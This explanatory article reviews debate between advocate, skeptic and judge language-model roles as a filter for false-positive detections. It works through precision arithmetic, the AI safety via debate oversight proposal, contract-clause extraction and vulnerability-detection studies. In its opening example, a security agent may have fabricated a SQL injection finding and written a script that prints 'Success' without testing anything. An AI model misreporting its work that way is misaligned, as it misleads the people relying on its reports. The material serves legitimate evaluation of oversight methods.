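# Advocate, skeptic and judge: using debate between language-model roles to check flagged detections

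## What the method is and how false positives are counted

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can search material for things of a given type, such as flaws in software, invented clauses in a contract summary, or harmful replies in a chat log. Each item it marks is called a flag, and many flags are false alarms. Debate between roles is a way to sort the flags after the search. One instance of a model, the advocate, argues that a flag is correct. Another, the skeptic, argues that it is a false alarm. A third, the judge, reads both arguments, decides whether the flag is correct, and states how confident it is. The three may be copies of one model with different instructions, or three different models.

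### One flag from report to verdict

A security agent, which is a language model with tools for probing websites, reported a critical SQL injection flaw in a site's login page. This kind of flaw lets an attacker type database commands into a form field and have the site's database run them. The agent had also written a short attack script, which printed "Success". INSERT CHAOS's *The Prover, The Skeptic, and The Judge*, a blog post by a security practitioner, uses this report to show how little a confident write-up proves. The agent could have produced the same write-up without finding a real flaw. The login page may have returned a server error for some unrelated reason, which the model took for a successful injection. The script may have printed "Success" without testing for anything. The model may have made the whole thing up from the many security reports in its training data.

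The advocate (the post's "Prover") makes the best case that the flaw is real, running the attack live and handing over the output. The skeptic then tries to disprove the finding. It resends the recorded request unaltered and checks the response. It fetches the same page while logged out, since publicly visible content has not leaked. It also turns off automatic redirects, because a tool that quietly follows a redirect to the login page will report a normal response, which is easy to mistake for a login bypass. The judge runs no tests. It weighs the two sides and returns one of four verdicts, with high, medium or low confidence: confirmed, refuted, inconclusive, or needs-manual, which covers flaws that only a person or a destructive test could prove.

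The post's sample ruling confirms the login flaw with high confidence but lowers its severity from critical to medium. The right verdict would have been "refuted" if the "leaked" content had appeared on the logged-out page, or "inconclusive" if a firewall had started blocking the requests halfway through.

In general form the procedure runs as follows.

1. The detector examines every item and flags those it takes for instances of the thing sought.
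2. The advocate argues that a given flag is right and cites evidence.
3. The skeptic replies that the flag is a false positive, using the same evidence or new checks of its own.
4. The judge reads both sides and returns a verdict (uphold or dismiss) and a confidence.
5. If the confidence reaches a preset level, the confidence threshold, the verdict takes effect and the debate ends.
6. If it does not, the advocate and the skeptic argue another round, each answering the other, and the judge rules again.
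7. If the debate reaches the round limit without a sufficiently confident verdict, the case is unresolved and a default applies, such as keeping the flag or passing it to a person.

The prompt for INSERT CHAOS's version tells the model to treat each finding as a match in three rounds, gives instructions for each role, and ends with "Do not let the Prover round go unchallenged." Most of the detail is in a separate checklist for the skeptic, and the author thinks the method depends on it. According to the author, simply telling the model to be skeptical achieves nothing, and a skeptic with a thin prompt accepts every finding. Under the checklist, the judge may confirm a finding only if it is supported by output captured in the current session. The post gives no figures for how many false flags the procedure removed or how many real ones it lost, so it illustrates the design without testing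 it.

Systems differ most in the last three steps. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most multi-model systems settle on an answer through a judge, a majority vote or consensus, and that nearly all of them cap the number of rounds. The judge in *ZoFia* (2025), a fake-news detector, gives a one-letter answer meaning real, fake or continue, and uses no numerical threshold. If the answer is still "continue" after five rounds, the system reports insufficient evidence.

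Debates seem to rarely run long when designers let them stop early. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) used debate to compare pairs of chatbot answers, and 58% of the debates settled by the second round. Forcing the remaining rounds changed only 6% of verdicts. Quick agreement is not always a good sign, though. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of six model judges was unanimous on 55.4% of cases before any discussion and on 95.3% after one round, which left later rounds with little to change.

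Comparing systems by role name can mislead, because "advocate" means different things in different systems. In Harrasse and colleagues' system, advocates defend each of two competing answers. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), which checks whether a source supports a claim, the advocate defends the claim. If the flag is "this claim has no support", that advocate argues against the flag, which is the skeptic's role.

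### Precision, recall and the base rate

Four counts describe how well a detector, or a detector with a debate behind it, has done. A true positive is a real instance that ends up with a flag. A false positive is a flag on an item that is not an instance of the thing sought. A false negative is a real instance that the detector never flagged, or that it flagged and the debate then wrongly dismissed. A true negative is an item that is not an instance and carries no flag at the end. Three ratios follow:

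- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- false-positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real instances, while the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged. When real instances are rare, a detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have poor precision.

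Suppose that 100 of 10,000 items are real. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 90 of them, along with 495 of the other 9,900. Of these 585 flags, 15.4% are correct. Now suppose that a debate upholds 95% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones.

| | Detector alone | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Real items still flagged | 90 | 85.5 |
| False flags | 495 | 99 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 46.3% |
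| Recall | 90% | 85.5% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |

After the debate, a reviewer reads about two flags for each real finding, down from six or seven. The debate also removes some real findings that the detector had flagged, 4.5 on average over many runs.

The debate cannot recover the ten real items that the detector missed, because it only reviews flagged items. Even a perfect debate would therefore leave recall at 90%. Final recall is the detector's recall times the share of true flags that the debate upholds, here 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. This is a reason to set the detector to flag more items and use the debate to remove false flags, provided the debate can handle the extra ones.

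Precision is easier to calculate in odds, because each stage multiplies them by a single ratio. Before any search, the odds that an item is real are 1 to 99. The detector multiplies the odds for flagged items by its recall divided by its false-positive rate, 0.90/0.05 = 18. The debate multiplies them again by the share of true flags it upholds divided by the share of false flags it upholds, 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. The final odds are 0.86 to 1, a precision of 46.3%. To reach 90% precision while still upholding 95% of the true flags, the debate could uphold only about 1.9% of the false ones, nine or ten out of 495.

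Precision after the debate depends as much on the starting odds as on the quality of the debate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 items were real, the same detector would start at 66.7% precision and the same debate would raise it to 90.5%. Precision measured on a test set with many real instances is therefore a poor guide to precision where they are rare. The two uphold rates are a better guide, though they also change when the false flags become more convincing.

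Real detectors can produce lists as poor as the one in the example. *One note in three* (2026) is an audit of three AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. A model proposed 13,678 candidate findings, and the 5,898 it rated as important went to two skeptics. One refuted 90.6% of them and the other 81.3%. These rates don't measure precision, because a skeptic that rejected everything would score 100% while missing every real finding. Testing the method therefore requires knowing which flags were real. *VeRA* (2026), a system that uses debate to check answers to mathematical problems, counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately because they do different kinds of damage.

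### Why not just ask the model whether it is sure?

A single follow-up question would take far less compute than a debate, but it works badly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the models of that time struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying.

Later models differ widely in how they respond to being challenged. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions to four models and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 dropped from 133 right answers to 67, because it abandoned 72 correct answers and repaired only 6 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 169 to 174. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, going from 131 to 132, but it fell to 49 when the follow-up was "You are wrong!" Newer models have replaced these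 and may score differently. But a check is a poor filter if its effect depends this much on the model and the wording.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) suggests that the missing element is information containing the correct answer. Using short factual questions and fairly small open models, Tran tested the effect of doubting an answer separately from the effect of the information that comes with the doubt. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave 81 wrong answers that were still wrong after a first re-ask. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing. In a further test across four models, one retrieved sentence corrected 67–76% of such persistent errors when it contained the answer, and at most 16%, even on the most generous scoring, when it did not.

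The best reason to expect opposing roles to help is probably that both sides have to look for evidence, which can change a judge's mind when unsupported doubt would not. A skeptic told to refute a flag has to check things like the logged-out page or the actual text of the contract, and the advocate has to search just as hard for evidence that supports the flag. But Tran also found that plausible wrong answers from the user overturned correct ones, so a skeptic with a convincing but false objection can talk a judge out of a real finding.

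The other reason is that the judge has no finding of its own to defend. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) describes how a model that has settled on an answer tends to produce no new ideas when it reflects on that answer, even if the answer is wrong. To address this, the paper proposes an earlier setup similar to the advocate, skeptic and judge, with an affirmative debater, a negative debater, and a judge who ends the debate or orders another round, up to a limit. The paper tested debate on answering questions rather than checking flags. On 200 arithmetic questions with misleading wording, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate.

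Some of this attachment depends on where the text appears in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models fail, on average 64.5% of the time, to correct errors in their own output that they can correct in someone else's. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models' ratings of code patches scored 0.99 at separating working patches from failing ones in a fresh context (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but 0.89 to 0.92 when the model had just written the patch in the same conversation.

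So a fresh context may provide much of the benefit, even with the same model in it. INSERT CHAOS reaches this view from practice. Having one session play all three parts in turn still helps, but the author trusts the version in which the skeptic sees only the advocate's claim and evidence, not its private reasoning. The scribe audit also supports this view, since the harsher of its two skeptics was the same model that had proposed the candidates. A fresh context cannot remove an error that every copy makes because they share the same training or the same incomplete evidence.

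It is less clear whether the arguments themselves help. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an essay on experiments with code and logic, proposes that they can, because a critic can direct the dispute to one part of a large problem and leave the judge only that part to check. But when Elasky and Nakasako deleted the speeches and showed the judge only the proposed answers, accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition. Where debate did harm, it made the judge endorse wrong solutions more often. If that holds for flags, the skeptic is worth including for the new checks it runs rather than for its arguments.

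### From a training proposal to a filter

The idea of having models debate before a judge comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). It was proposed as a way to supervise AI systems whose answers are too hard for a person to check directly, rather than to check flagged detections. In the game, two AI agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, and training rewards each agent for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

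Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where one agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only the final point in dispute, rather than compare every merit of both places. Irving and colleagues made this precise by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge limited to fast computation who checks a single answer can handle the problems in the class NP. With ideal debaters, the same judge could handle those in PSPACE, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is much larger.

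Language models in 2018 were too weak to test debate in words, so the experiment used images of handwritten digits. A judge program shown six random pixels of an image identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the six pixels.

In an early test of debate in natural language, a 2022 study described in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, people who heard model-written arguments for different answers to a hard multiple-choice test did no better than those who had no contact with a model. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first evidence that debate helps a judge on a realistic task. People argued over the right answer to questions about a short story that the judge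 could not read. Judges reached 84% accuracy, against 74% when they heard from a single adviser who had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate brought no gain. Judges were overconfident when they felt most certain, and in a third of their mistakes they had ended the debate too soon.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. With debate, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%. With a single adviser they reached 54% and 78%, and with no help 48% and 60%. A Google DeepMind team reported gains on a wider range of tasks that year, but Zachary Kenton, who co-led that work, warned in Quanta Magazine that details as trivial as who speaks last can sway a model.

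Most of this research uses debate to train or supervise a model, and its results apply only partly to checking flags. In the 2018 proposal, agents are trained through debate and can afterwards answer without debating. A filter usually involves no training. It runs a debate on every flag, which uses compute each time, and it relies on instructions, whereas Irving and colleagues relied on agents that had learned from many defeats that lying loses. Their debaters could also choose what to argue and could even agree, but a filter assigns the sides in advance, so one role has to argue for something false on every flag.

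The experiments also gave the debaters a story that the judge could not see, which left them more to contribute than when all three roles can read the same code or contract. Each question had two answers, exactly one of them right, so the odds were even, whereas flags are not evenly split between true and false. Of the 585 flags in the example above, a judge that is right 76% of the time on both true and false flags would uphold about 68 of the 90 true ones and 119 of the 495 false ones. Precision would rise from 15.4% to 36.5%, but nearly a quarter of the true flags would be lost.

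## Contract clauses: a debate that removes invented findings

Lawyers reviewing a contract look for particular clauses, such as a cap on liability or a ban on working for competitors, and check what each one requires. A language model doing this job can report a clause that isn't in the contract or misstate a real one. Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, counted both kinds of error before and after a small open model debated its own extractions. The debate removed 45% of the invented clauses, but the number of misread ones hardly changed.

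The answer key was the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD). Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training labelled 41 types of clause in 510 commercial contracts, and three more annotators checked each label (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). The contracts come from US company filings and are more complicated than most. The labels also show which clause types each contract lacks, so it is easy to count inventions, where the model reports a type of clause that the contract doesn't have according to CUAD.

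### Six roles and two gates

Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open model that uses only 4 billion of its parameters at a time, first reads the whole contract and answers for all 41 clause types in one output. For each type it either copies out the relevant text or answers "not present". The pipeline then reviews the answers one by one, with six roles:

1. The skeptic challenges the answer, using questions chosen for that type of claim.
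2. The advocate (the paper's "Supporter") defends the answer and may rely only on verbatim quotes from the contract.
3. The re-extractor returns to the contract and extracts again if the skeptic objects in the first round that the model picked the wrong clause. It runs at most once.
4. The arbiter steps in if the two sides still disagree after two rounds, which is the round limit. It keeps the original answer unless the evidence against it is strong, though other systems break deadlocks differently.
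5. The verifier searches the contract independently and checks whether what it finds fits the definition of the clause type.
6. The judge reads the debate, the verifier's report and any assessment from the arbiter, and makes the decision.

If the skeptic and the advocate agree early, the case goes straight to the verifier.

Two fixed rules, which Yadav and Gurugubelli call gates, limit what the judge can change. They serve the same purpose as a confidence threshold in other systems. The judge can add a clause that the first extraction lacked only if the verifier's search found it and the debate ended in agreement. It can delete a clause only if the verifier did not confirm it, so a confirmed clause stays even if the debate goes against it.

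Additions were made harder because models in an earlier benchmark tended to invent clauses more often than they missed them. This wasn't true of every model, and Gemma's two error rates were almost equal. But most clause types are absent from any given contract, so Gemma still invented more than twice as many clauses as it missed.

In a made-up case, the extractor reports a liability cap in a contract that says only that neither party owes the other consequential damages. The instructions for this clause type require a maximum amount or a formula and note that excluding certain damages is typically not a cap. The skeptic asks whether the contract states a maximum. The advocate can quote the sentence about consequential damages, but that sentence contains no amount. The verifier looks for a cap and finds none, so the judge may delete the finding. If both debaters had overlooked a cap in another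 section and the verifier had found it, the gate would have blocked the deletion.

The pipeline also reviews "not present" answers. It can therefore recover clauses that the first extraction missed.

### Questions fitted to known errors

Yadav and Gurugubelli based the skeptic's questions on measured failures. Four other models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) extracted clauses from all 510 contracts three times, producing 249,252 answers. The clause types fall into four groups by what makes a claim of that type hard to verify. The error rates below cover only clauses that the models correctly reported as present.

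| Claim type | Clause types | Wrong content, range over four models | What the skeptic asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 5, such as liability caps | 67–74% | Does this exact value appear in the contract, or is it a typical value for such clauses? Is the unit right? Is an "up to" or "at least" missing? |
| Obligation or entitlement | 27, such as non-compete clauses | 65–74% | Does the extraction keep the contract's "shall" or "may"? Does it include every trigger, exception and limit of scope? |
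| Factual | 3, such as governing law | 36–47% | Does the contract state this, or does it come from outside knowledge? Is the legal name exact? |
| Temporal | 6, such as renewal terms | 29–35% | Does the contract state the date or period, or did the model infer it? Is the unit exact, given that 30 days is not one month? |

Averaged over all types, the four models had similar error rates, between 51% and 57%, so the averages can't be used to decide where a skeptic should look. The numeric errors are the most informative, because the models got most of the numeric clauses wrong even though the extraction prompt specified what does not count as each one. Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect that the models fall back on values common in their training data, such as a liability cap of $5 million or $10 million.

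Models also differ in the kinds of errors they make. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B both misstated about 52% of the clauses they found, but 23.7% of Qwen's misstatements left out a condition in the answer key, while 21.0% of GPT-5.2's added one that was not there. A skeptic should therefore look mainly for missing conditions when checking Qwen, and for claims the contract doesn't support when checking GPT-5.2. The obligation questions in the table focus more on omissions, so they would suit Qwen better.

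### Results on 120 contracts

The debate test was a single run over 120 contracts and all 41 clause types, which produced 4,920 answers. Gemma did both the original extraction and the debate, so the improvement cannot come from using a stronger model. The table uses the paper's term "false-acceptance rate" for the false-positive rate. The false-rejection rate is the share of real clauses missed.

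| | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 524 | 287 |
| False-acceptance rate | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| False-rejection rate | 15.8% | 14.4% |
| True detections (calculated) | about 1,275 | about 1,297 |
| Precision (calculated) | about 71% | about 82% |
| Real clauses with wrong content | 642 | 641 |
| Real clauses found with the right content | 41.8% | 43.3% |

Yadav and Gurugubelli do not report the number of true detections or the precision, but both can be calculated from their figures. Before the debate, Gemma invented 524 clauses and misread 642. These 1,166 errors were 64.8% of the clauses it reported, so it reported about 1,799, of which about 1,275 were real, counting the misread ones. After the debate, 928 errors made up 58.6% of the reported clauses, which gives about 1,584 reported clauses and 1,297 real ones. The false-rejection rates are consistent with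 these numbers, since both rates imply that the contracts contained about 1,515 real clauses.

Precision therefore rose by about 11 percentage points, and recall rose slightly, from 84.2% to 85.6%. The pipeline could add clauses as well as delete them, so overall it avoided the drop in recall that filtering usually causes.

The net figures do not show the errors that the pipeline introduced, though. It changed 12.8% of the answers, or about 630, but the number of wrong answers about whether a clause was present fell by only about 258. If each change switched an answer between "present" and "not present", about 444 changes corrected an error and about 186, or three in ten, introduced one. The published figures do not show how many of these 186 changes deleted real clauses.

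Real clauses were also common in this test, accounting for almost a third of the answers. If only one answer in ten concerned a real clause and the two error rates stayed the same, the debate would raise precision from about 38% to 53%, and nearly half of the remaining findings would still be false.

Debate probably helps more when there are more invented findings to remove. Yadav and Gurugubelli chose Gemma because it had the worst overall score of the models they compared. After the debate it had the best average rank across five measures, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2, but the other models were tested without debate. Llama 3.3 70B had a false-acceptance rate of 7.6% without debate, although it missed 17.9% of real clauses. An older, small extractor tuned for high recall did much worse, returning text for 45.4% of the questions that had no labelled clause (Tekin, 2026, *Abstention Errors and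 Segment Support in CUAD*).

The evidence for fitting questions to claim types is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. The false-acceptance rate fell by 8.2 percentage points for obligations, 5.8 for factual claims, 3.6 for numeric claims and 2.4 for temporal claims. Yadav and Gurugubelli say they predicted this order before running the debate, but numeric claims had been among the worst for content and improved less than factual claims.

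The factual result may also rest on very few cases. All 102 contracts that Tekin examined had a document name and named parties, so a model could not invent either one. Only governing law could be invented, because it was missing from 19 contracts. If the 120 contracts in the debate test were similar, a drop of 5.8 points amounts to one or two clauses. Most other clause types also have few cases, since only nine of the 41 were present in at least 30 contracts and missing from at least 30.

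### Why misread clauses survive

Requiring the advocate to quote the contract works well against invented findings. If the contract has no non-compete clause, the advocate has nothing suitable to quote, and the verifier's search should also find nothing. The skeptic can then point out that the evidence is missing without needing the right answer.

Misreading is harder to expose because the advocate can quote a real passage. Suppose a supplier must indemnify the buyer "except as provided in Section 4.2", and the extraction leaves out the exception. The advocate can quote the main part of the sentence word for word. The verifier confirms that the contract contains such a clause, which also prevents the extraction from being deleted. To correct the error, the skeptic would have to notice the missing words and see that they change the obligation.

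Work on a different kind of document shows the same limit. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotes that a model had supplied as evidence for facts about plants and animals, and found 90% of them word for word in the source text. As the paper points out, such a match proves only that the quote exists, not that it supports the stated fact or that the fact is true.

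Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute the unchanged count of misread clauses to shared prior beliefs. The extractor and the skeptic are the same model, so if training has taught it to expect a certain liability cap, that value looks right in both roles. Research on other tasks gives this some support. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models as checkers of answers to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. Checking helped least when a model reviewed its own answers and most when the checker came from a different model family. The benefit also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. A skeptic from another family might therefore catch more misread clauses, but Yadav and Gurugubelli did not try one.

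A model's own knowledge is also a poor substitute for the text of a contract. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly answered 70% of questions about invented business vocabularies without definitions, 71% with definitions it wrote from prior knowledge, and 97% with definitions from the source. A skeptic that relies on general knowledge of such clauses would help about as little as the self-written definitions did. But access to the text was not enough for Gemma, which had the whole contract and still misread it.

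How plausible an error is can also affect whether a model corrects it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) showed a model wrong answers to 1,929 questions. The model replaced 99% of the answers that belonged to a different question, 93% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and only 75% of the plausible ones. An invented clause often resembles the clearly wrong answers, since nothing in the contract matches it, while a misread clause resembles the plausible ones. The contract debate did far worse than 75% on misread clauses. One likely reason is that the model in the paper had usually answered the questions correctly before it saw the wrong answers, whereas Gemma had produced the misreadings itself.

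*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general condition: debate can beat a simple vote only if someone proposes the correct answer and the final step recognises it. To dismiss an invented clause, the skeptic only has to propose "not present", which is always available, but correcting a misread clause requires one of the roles to come up with the right reading.

The pipeline's design may be as much the cause as shared beliefs. The re-extractor runs only when the skeptic says that the model picked the wrong clause. If the model picked the right clause but left out an exception, no step extracts the text again. The gates also check only whether a clause is present. The judge can rule on content, but the system has much more machinery for deleting a clause than for rewriting one. An experiment that let the re-extractor repair content would help separate the two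 explanations.

Some of the 641 remaining errors may not be misreadings. One external model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the content by comparing each extraction with the CUAD label, and its prompt did not include the contract. It had to reject any answer that contained a condition missing from the label, even if that condition was in the contract. The extraction prompt called for every exception, notice period and cross-reference, so an extraction could fail for being more complete than the label.

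*LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, left out CUAD partly because it can be unclear whether a shorter or a longer passage is the correct label. In the four-model benchmark, 62–71% of content errors were errors of scope, a category that could easily include such disagreements. No lawyer checked the external model's scores, so the number of real misreadings is uncertain. That uncertainty does not affect the fall in false positives, which Yadav and Gurugubelli counted directly from the CUAD labels.

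One result suggests that the skeptic's questions affected content. Before the debate, Gemma's errors on obligations dropped a condition more often than they added one. Afterwards, the two errors were almost equally common, which is the effect the skeptic's questions about missing exceptions were meant to have. But the total number of content errors barely changed, so the debate seems to have changed the kind of mistakes Gemma made more than the number. The shift was also small and depends on the same unvalidated scores.

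### How much of the gain comes from debate

The skeptic and the advocate agreed on 99.94% of the 4,920 answers, so the arbiter can have broken a deadlock in only about three cases, and its policy of keeping the original answer had almost no effect on the results. The debate ended after one round for 87.9% of answers. If the addition gate counts any agreement between the two sides as consensus, its consensus requirement was almost always met, and the verifier decided which clauses the judge could add.

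Such close agreement is weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* reports a control experiment in which a panel of model judges checking code looked at each case again without seeing one another's verdicts. Unanimity rose 79.6% as much as it did in a full debate. Much of the agreement about contract clauses could likewise come from Gemma taking a second look.

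The review also had an advantage over the original extraction because it considered each clause type separately, while Gemma had first answered for 41 types at once. If every role takes one model call, the review used about 21,000 calls and the extraction used 120. Asking Gemma about each clause again in a fresh conversation, with no opponent, might have removed many of the same invented findings. Yadav and Gurugubelli did not run this comparison.

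The verifier could also account for much of the improvement, because it searches the contract without relying on the debaters. So could the requirement to supply quotes, which does not need a debate. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) had models extract values from satellite test records and support each value with a verbatim quote. An ordinary program checked that the quote appeared in the records and matched the value, and deleted any value that failed. The check turned the remaining plausible errors into missing values, though its rules had been adjusted after inspecting the same records. It also deleted correct values whose quotes were incomplete, which reduced recall to 0.915 for one model and 0.893 for the other. A similar check on amounts and dates in contracts could catch some misreadings that the debate did not correct.

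An ablation that removed the debate but kept the verifier and the gates would show what the debate contributed. A second ablation could replace the tailored questions with general ones. *LegalHalluLens* reports neither. Its abstract nevertheless states that tailored challenges and gates outperform generic debate, even though its limitations section lists that comparison as future work. The experiment supports the pipeline as a whole but does not test the claim about tailored debate.

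*CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) did test a similar system without debate. The system answers questions about a central bank's annual report. It breaks each question into separate claims, sends those with weak evidence to an advocate and a skeptic, and then writes its answer. On 500 questions, removing the debate lowered faithfulness, a measure of how well the sources support the answers, from 0.889 to 0.770. That was the largest drop from removing any single part. Removing the final check of claims against their sources lowered it only to 0.845.

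This is better evidence for debate than the contract study offers, but it has a similar gap. Faria and colleagues compared debate with no debate, not with another check that used the same amount of computing. Without debate, their system scored slightly below a basic one that retrieved passages and answered once (0.780), so removing the debate may have disrupted the rest of the pipeline as well as taking away the arguments. A language model also computed the faithfulness scores.

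Experiments on reasoning questions have produced mixed results when comparing debate with methods that need less computation. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that a majority vote among independent answers accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to debate. With two newer small models, Zhao and colleagues got higher accuracy when they applied the final decision step after interaction than when they applied it directly to the initial answers. Neither experiment involved searching a long document for a clause that might not exist. For contract review, the closest equivalent would be to have Gemma check each clause several times independently, take a vote, and count how many of the 237 false positives removed by debate also disappear with voting alone.

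## Software vulnerabilities: courtroom roles and commercial scanners

A quotation can often settle whether a contract contains a clause. A claim about a software flaw is harder to settle because it concerns what a program would do with input that nobody has sent it yet. In *Let the Trial Begin*, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) built a mock court called VulTrial to judge such claims. It distinguished flawed code from harmless code somewhat better than a single model did, but it raised three times as many false alarms.

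### The four roles in VulTrial

VulTrial examines one function at a time, a function being a self-contained block of a program. Four instances of the same model take part:

1. The security researcher reads the function and lists possible flaws, with a reason and a likely impact for each. It is both the detector and the advocate.
2. The code author defends the function. It is the skeptic, though it may also concede a flaw and propose a fix.
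3. The moderator summarises both sides and decides nothing.
4. The review board is the judge. It labels each alleged flaw valid, partially valid or invalid, rates its severity and recommends an action.

The board does not state how confident it is in its rulings. Under a fixed rule, a function counts as vulnerable only if the board finds at least one flaw valid, rates it high in severity and recommends fixing it immediately. As tested, the rule treats a function as harmless if the board finds only moderately serious flaws in it. Users who want more warnings can loosen the rule.

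In one case, the function failed to check for negative indexes. The security researcher reported this and a supposed mishandling of data types. The code author conceded the first flaw and disputed the second. The board upheld the first and rated it high severity, which was enough to correctly flag the function. It called the second partially valid and advised monitoring it, since later code changes might turn it into a problem.

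### Results on near-identical code

The test set, PrimeVul, contains 435 pairs of C and C++ functions. One function in each pair has a known flaw and the other is harmless, but the two share at least 80% of their text. A model that relies on a general resemblance to risky code will therefore tend to give the same answer for both. Widyasari and colleagues compared VulTrial with a single model reasoning step by step, and with GPTLens, an earlier system in which an auditor proposes flaws and a critic scores them. They ran all three on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long since overtaken by newer models.

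The VulTrial paper mainly measures the share of pairs in which a system judges both functions correctly. With GPT-4o, VulTrial raised this share from 9.2% to 18.6%. The paper doesn't report false-positive rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures, because a false positive occurs whenever the system flags both functions in a pair or only the harmless one.

| GPT-4o system | Both functions right | Recall (calculated) | False-positive rate (calculated) | Precision (calculated) |
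|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 9.2% | 19.1% | 16.6% | 53.5% |
| GPTLens | 10.1% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| VulTrial | 18.6% | 59.8% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| VulTrial with a tuned moderator | 22.1% | 57.5% | 47.1% | 54.9% |

VulTrial flagged 229 of the 435 harmless functions, while the single model flagged 72. It also found 260 of the flawed functions, compared with the single model's 83. Precision barely changed, staying a little above the 50% that random flagging would give on this set. The trial mostly made the system flag more functions, both flawed and harmless, even though it was meant to weed out false alarms.

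VulTrial did improve somewhat on the single model. It got 81 pairs right and 50 backwards, a gap too wide to be chance, whereas the single model's 40 right and 29 backwards could easily be chance. But the pairwise score exaggerates the gain, because it rises when a system flags about half of all functions. Tossing a coin for each function would get both right in 25% of pairs, more than any version of VulTrial did, and would get another 25% backwards.

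This also undercuts the paper's argument about cost. Widyasari and colleagues point out that VulTrial running on the cheaper GPT-3.5 got 15.6% of pairs right, against 9.2% for GPT-4o alone, and cost slightly less ($7.46 against $8.10 for the whole test). But it got 68 pairs right and 62 backwards, which is no evidence that it could distinguish the two functions in a pair.

The number of accusations probably causes some of the false alarms. The GPT-4o security researcher alleged about four flaws per function, and a function is flagged if the board upholds even one. If the board wrongly upheld each allegation 15% of the time, independently, it would flag 48% of harmless functions.

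The scoring in GPTLens shows another way to lose precision. The critic is instructed to be harsh, but correctness, meaning whether the flaw is real, counts for only half of the final score. Severity and how profitable an attack would be make up the rest. A claim that scores 2 out of 9 for correctness and 8 for each of the other two reaches 5, the passing mark. In a filter, high scores for severity and profitability shouldn't make up for weak evidence that the flaw is real.

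PrimeVul is a deliberately hard test. Its harmless code resembles known flaws more closely than most harmless code does, so false-positive rates should be lower in ordinary use. The tests also covered only C and C++.

### What the skeptic and the extra rounds did

Widyasari and colleagues removed roles one at a time from the version with the tuned moderator, which had been trained further on 50 pairs of example functions. Without the skeptic, the system flagged 340 flawed functions and 320 harmless ones. With the skeptic, it flagged 250 flawed functions and 205 harmless ones, a net reduction of 90 real detections and 115 false positives.

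The skeptic therefore kept 74% of true flags and 64% of false ones. This multiplies the odds that a remaining flag is right by about 1.15, compared with 4.75 in the earlier worked example.

The judge mattered more. When the team removed the board and the moderator and counted a function as vulnerable if the skeptic conceded any allegation, the system flagged 97% of harmless functions. The untuned skeptic, though told to defend the code, conceded about two allegations for each one it refuted.

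The moderator's value is less clear. The paper reports that removing it cut the share of correct pairs from 22.1% to 7.4%. But all four figures in that result are identical to those from a different experiment, in which the team tuned three roles, so one set may be a copying error. Tuning the moderator helped a little. Its summaries became about 16% shorter, and the false-positive rate fell by 5.5 points, while recall fell by 2.3 points.

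Tuning the skeptic was less successful. The skeptic learned to refute four allegations for each one it conceded. The false-positive rate fell from 52.6% to 15.9%, but recall also fell, from 59.8% to 20.9%. The resulting rates are nearly the same as the single model's, but reaching them took several times as much computing.

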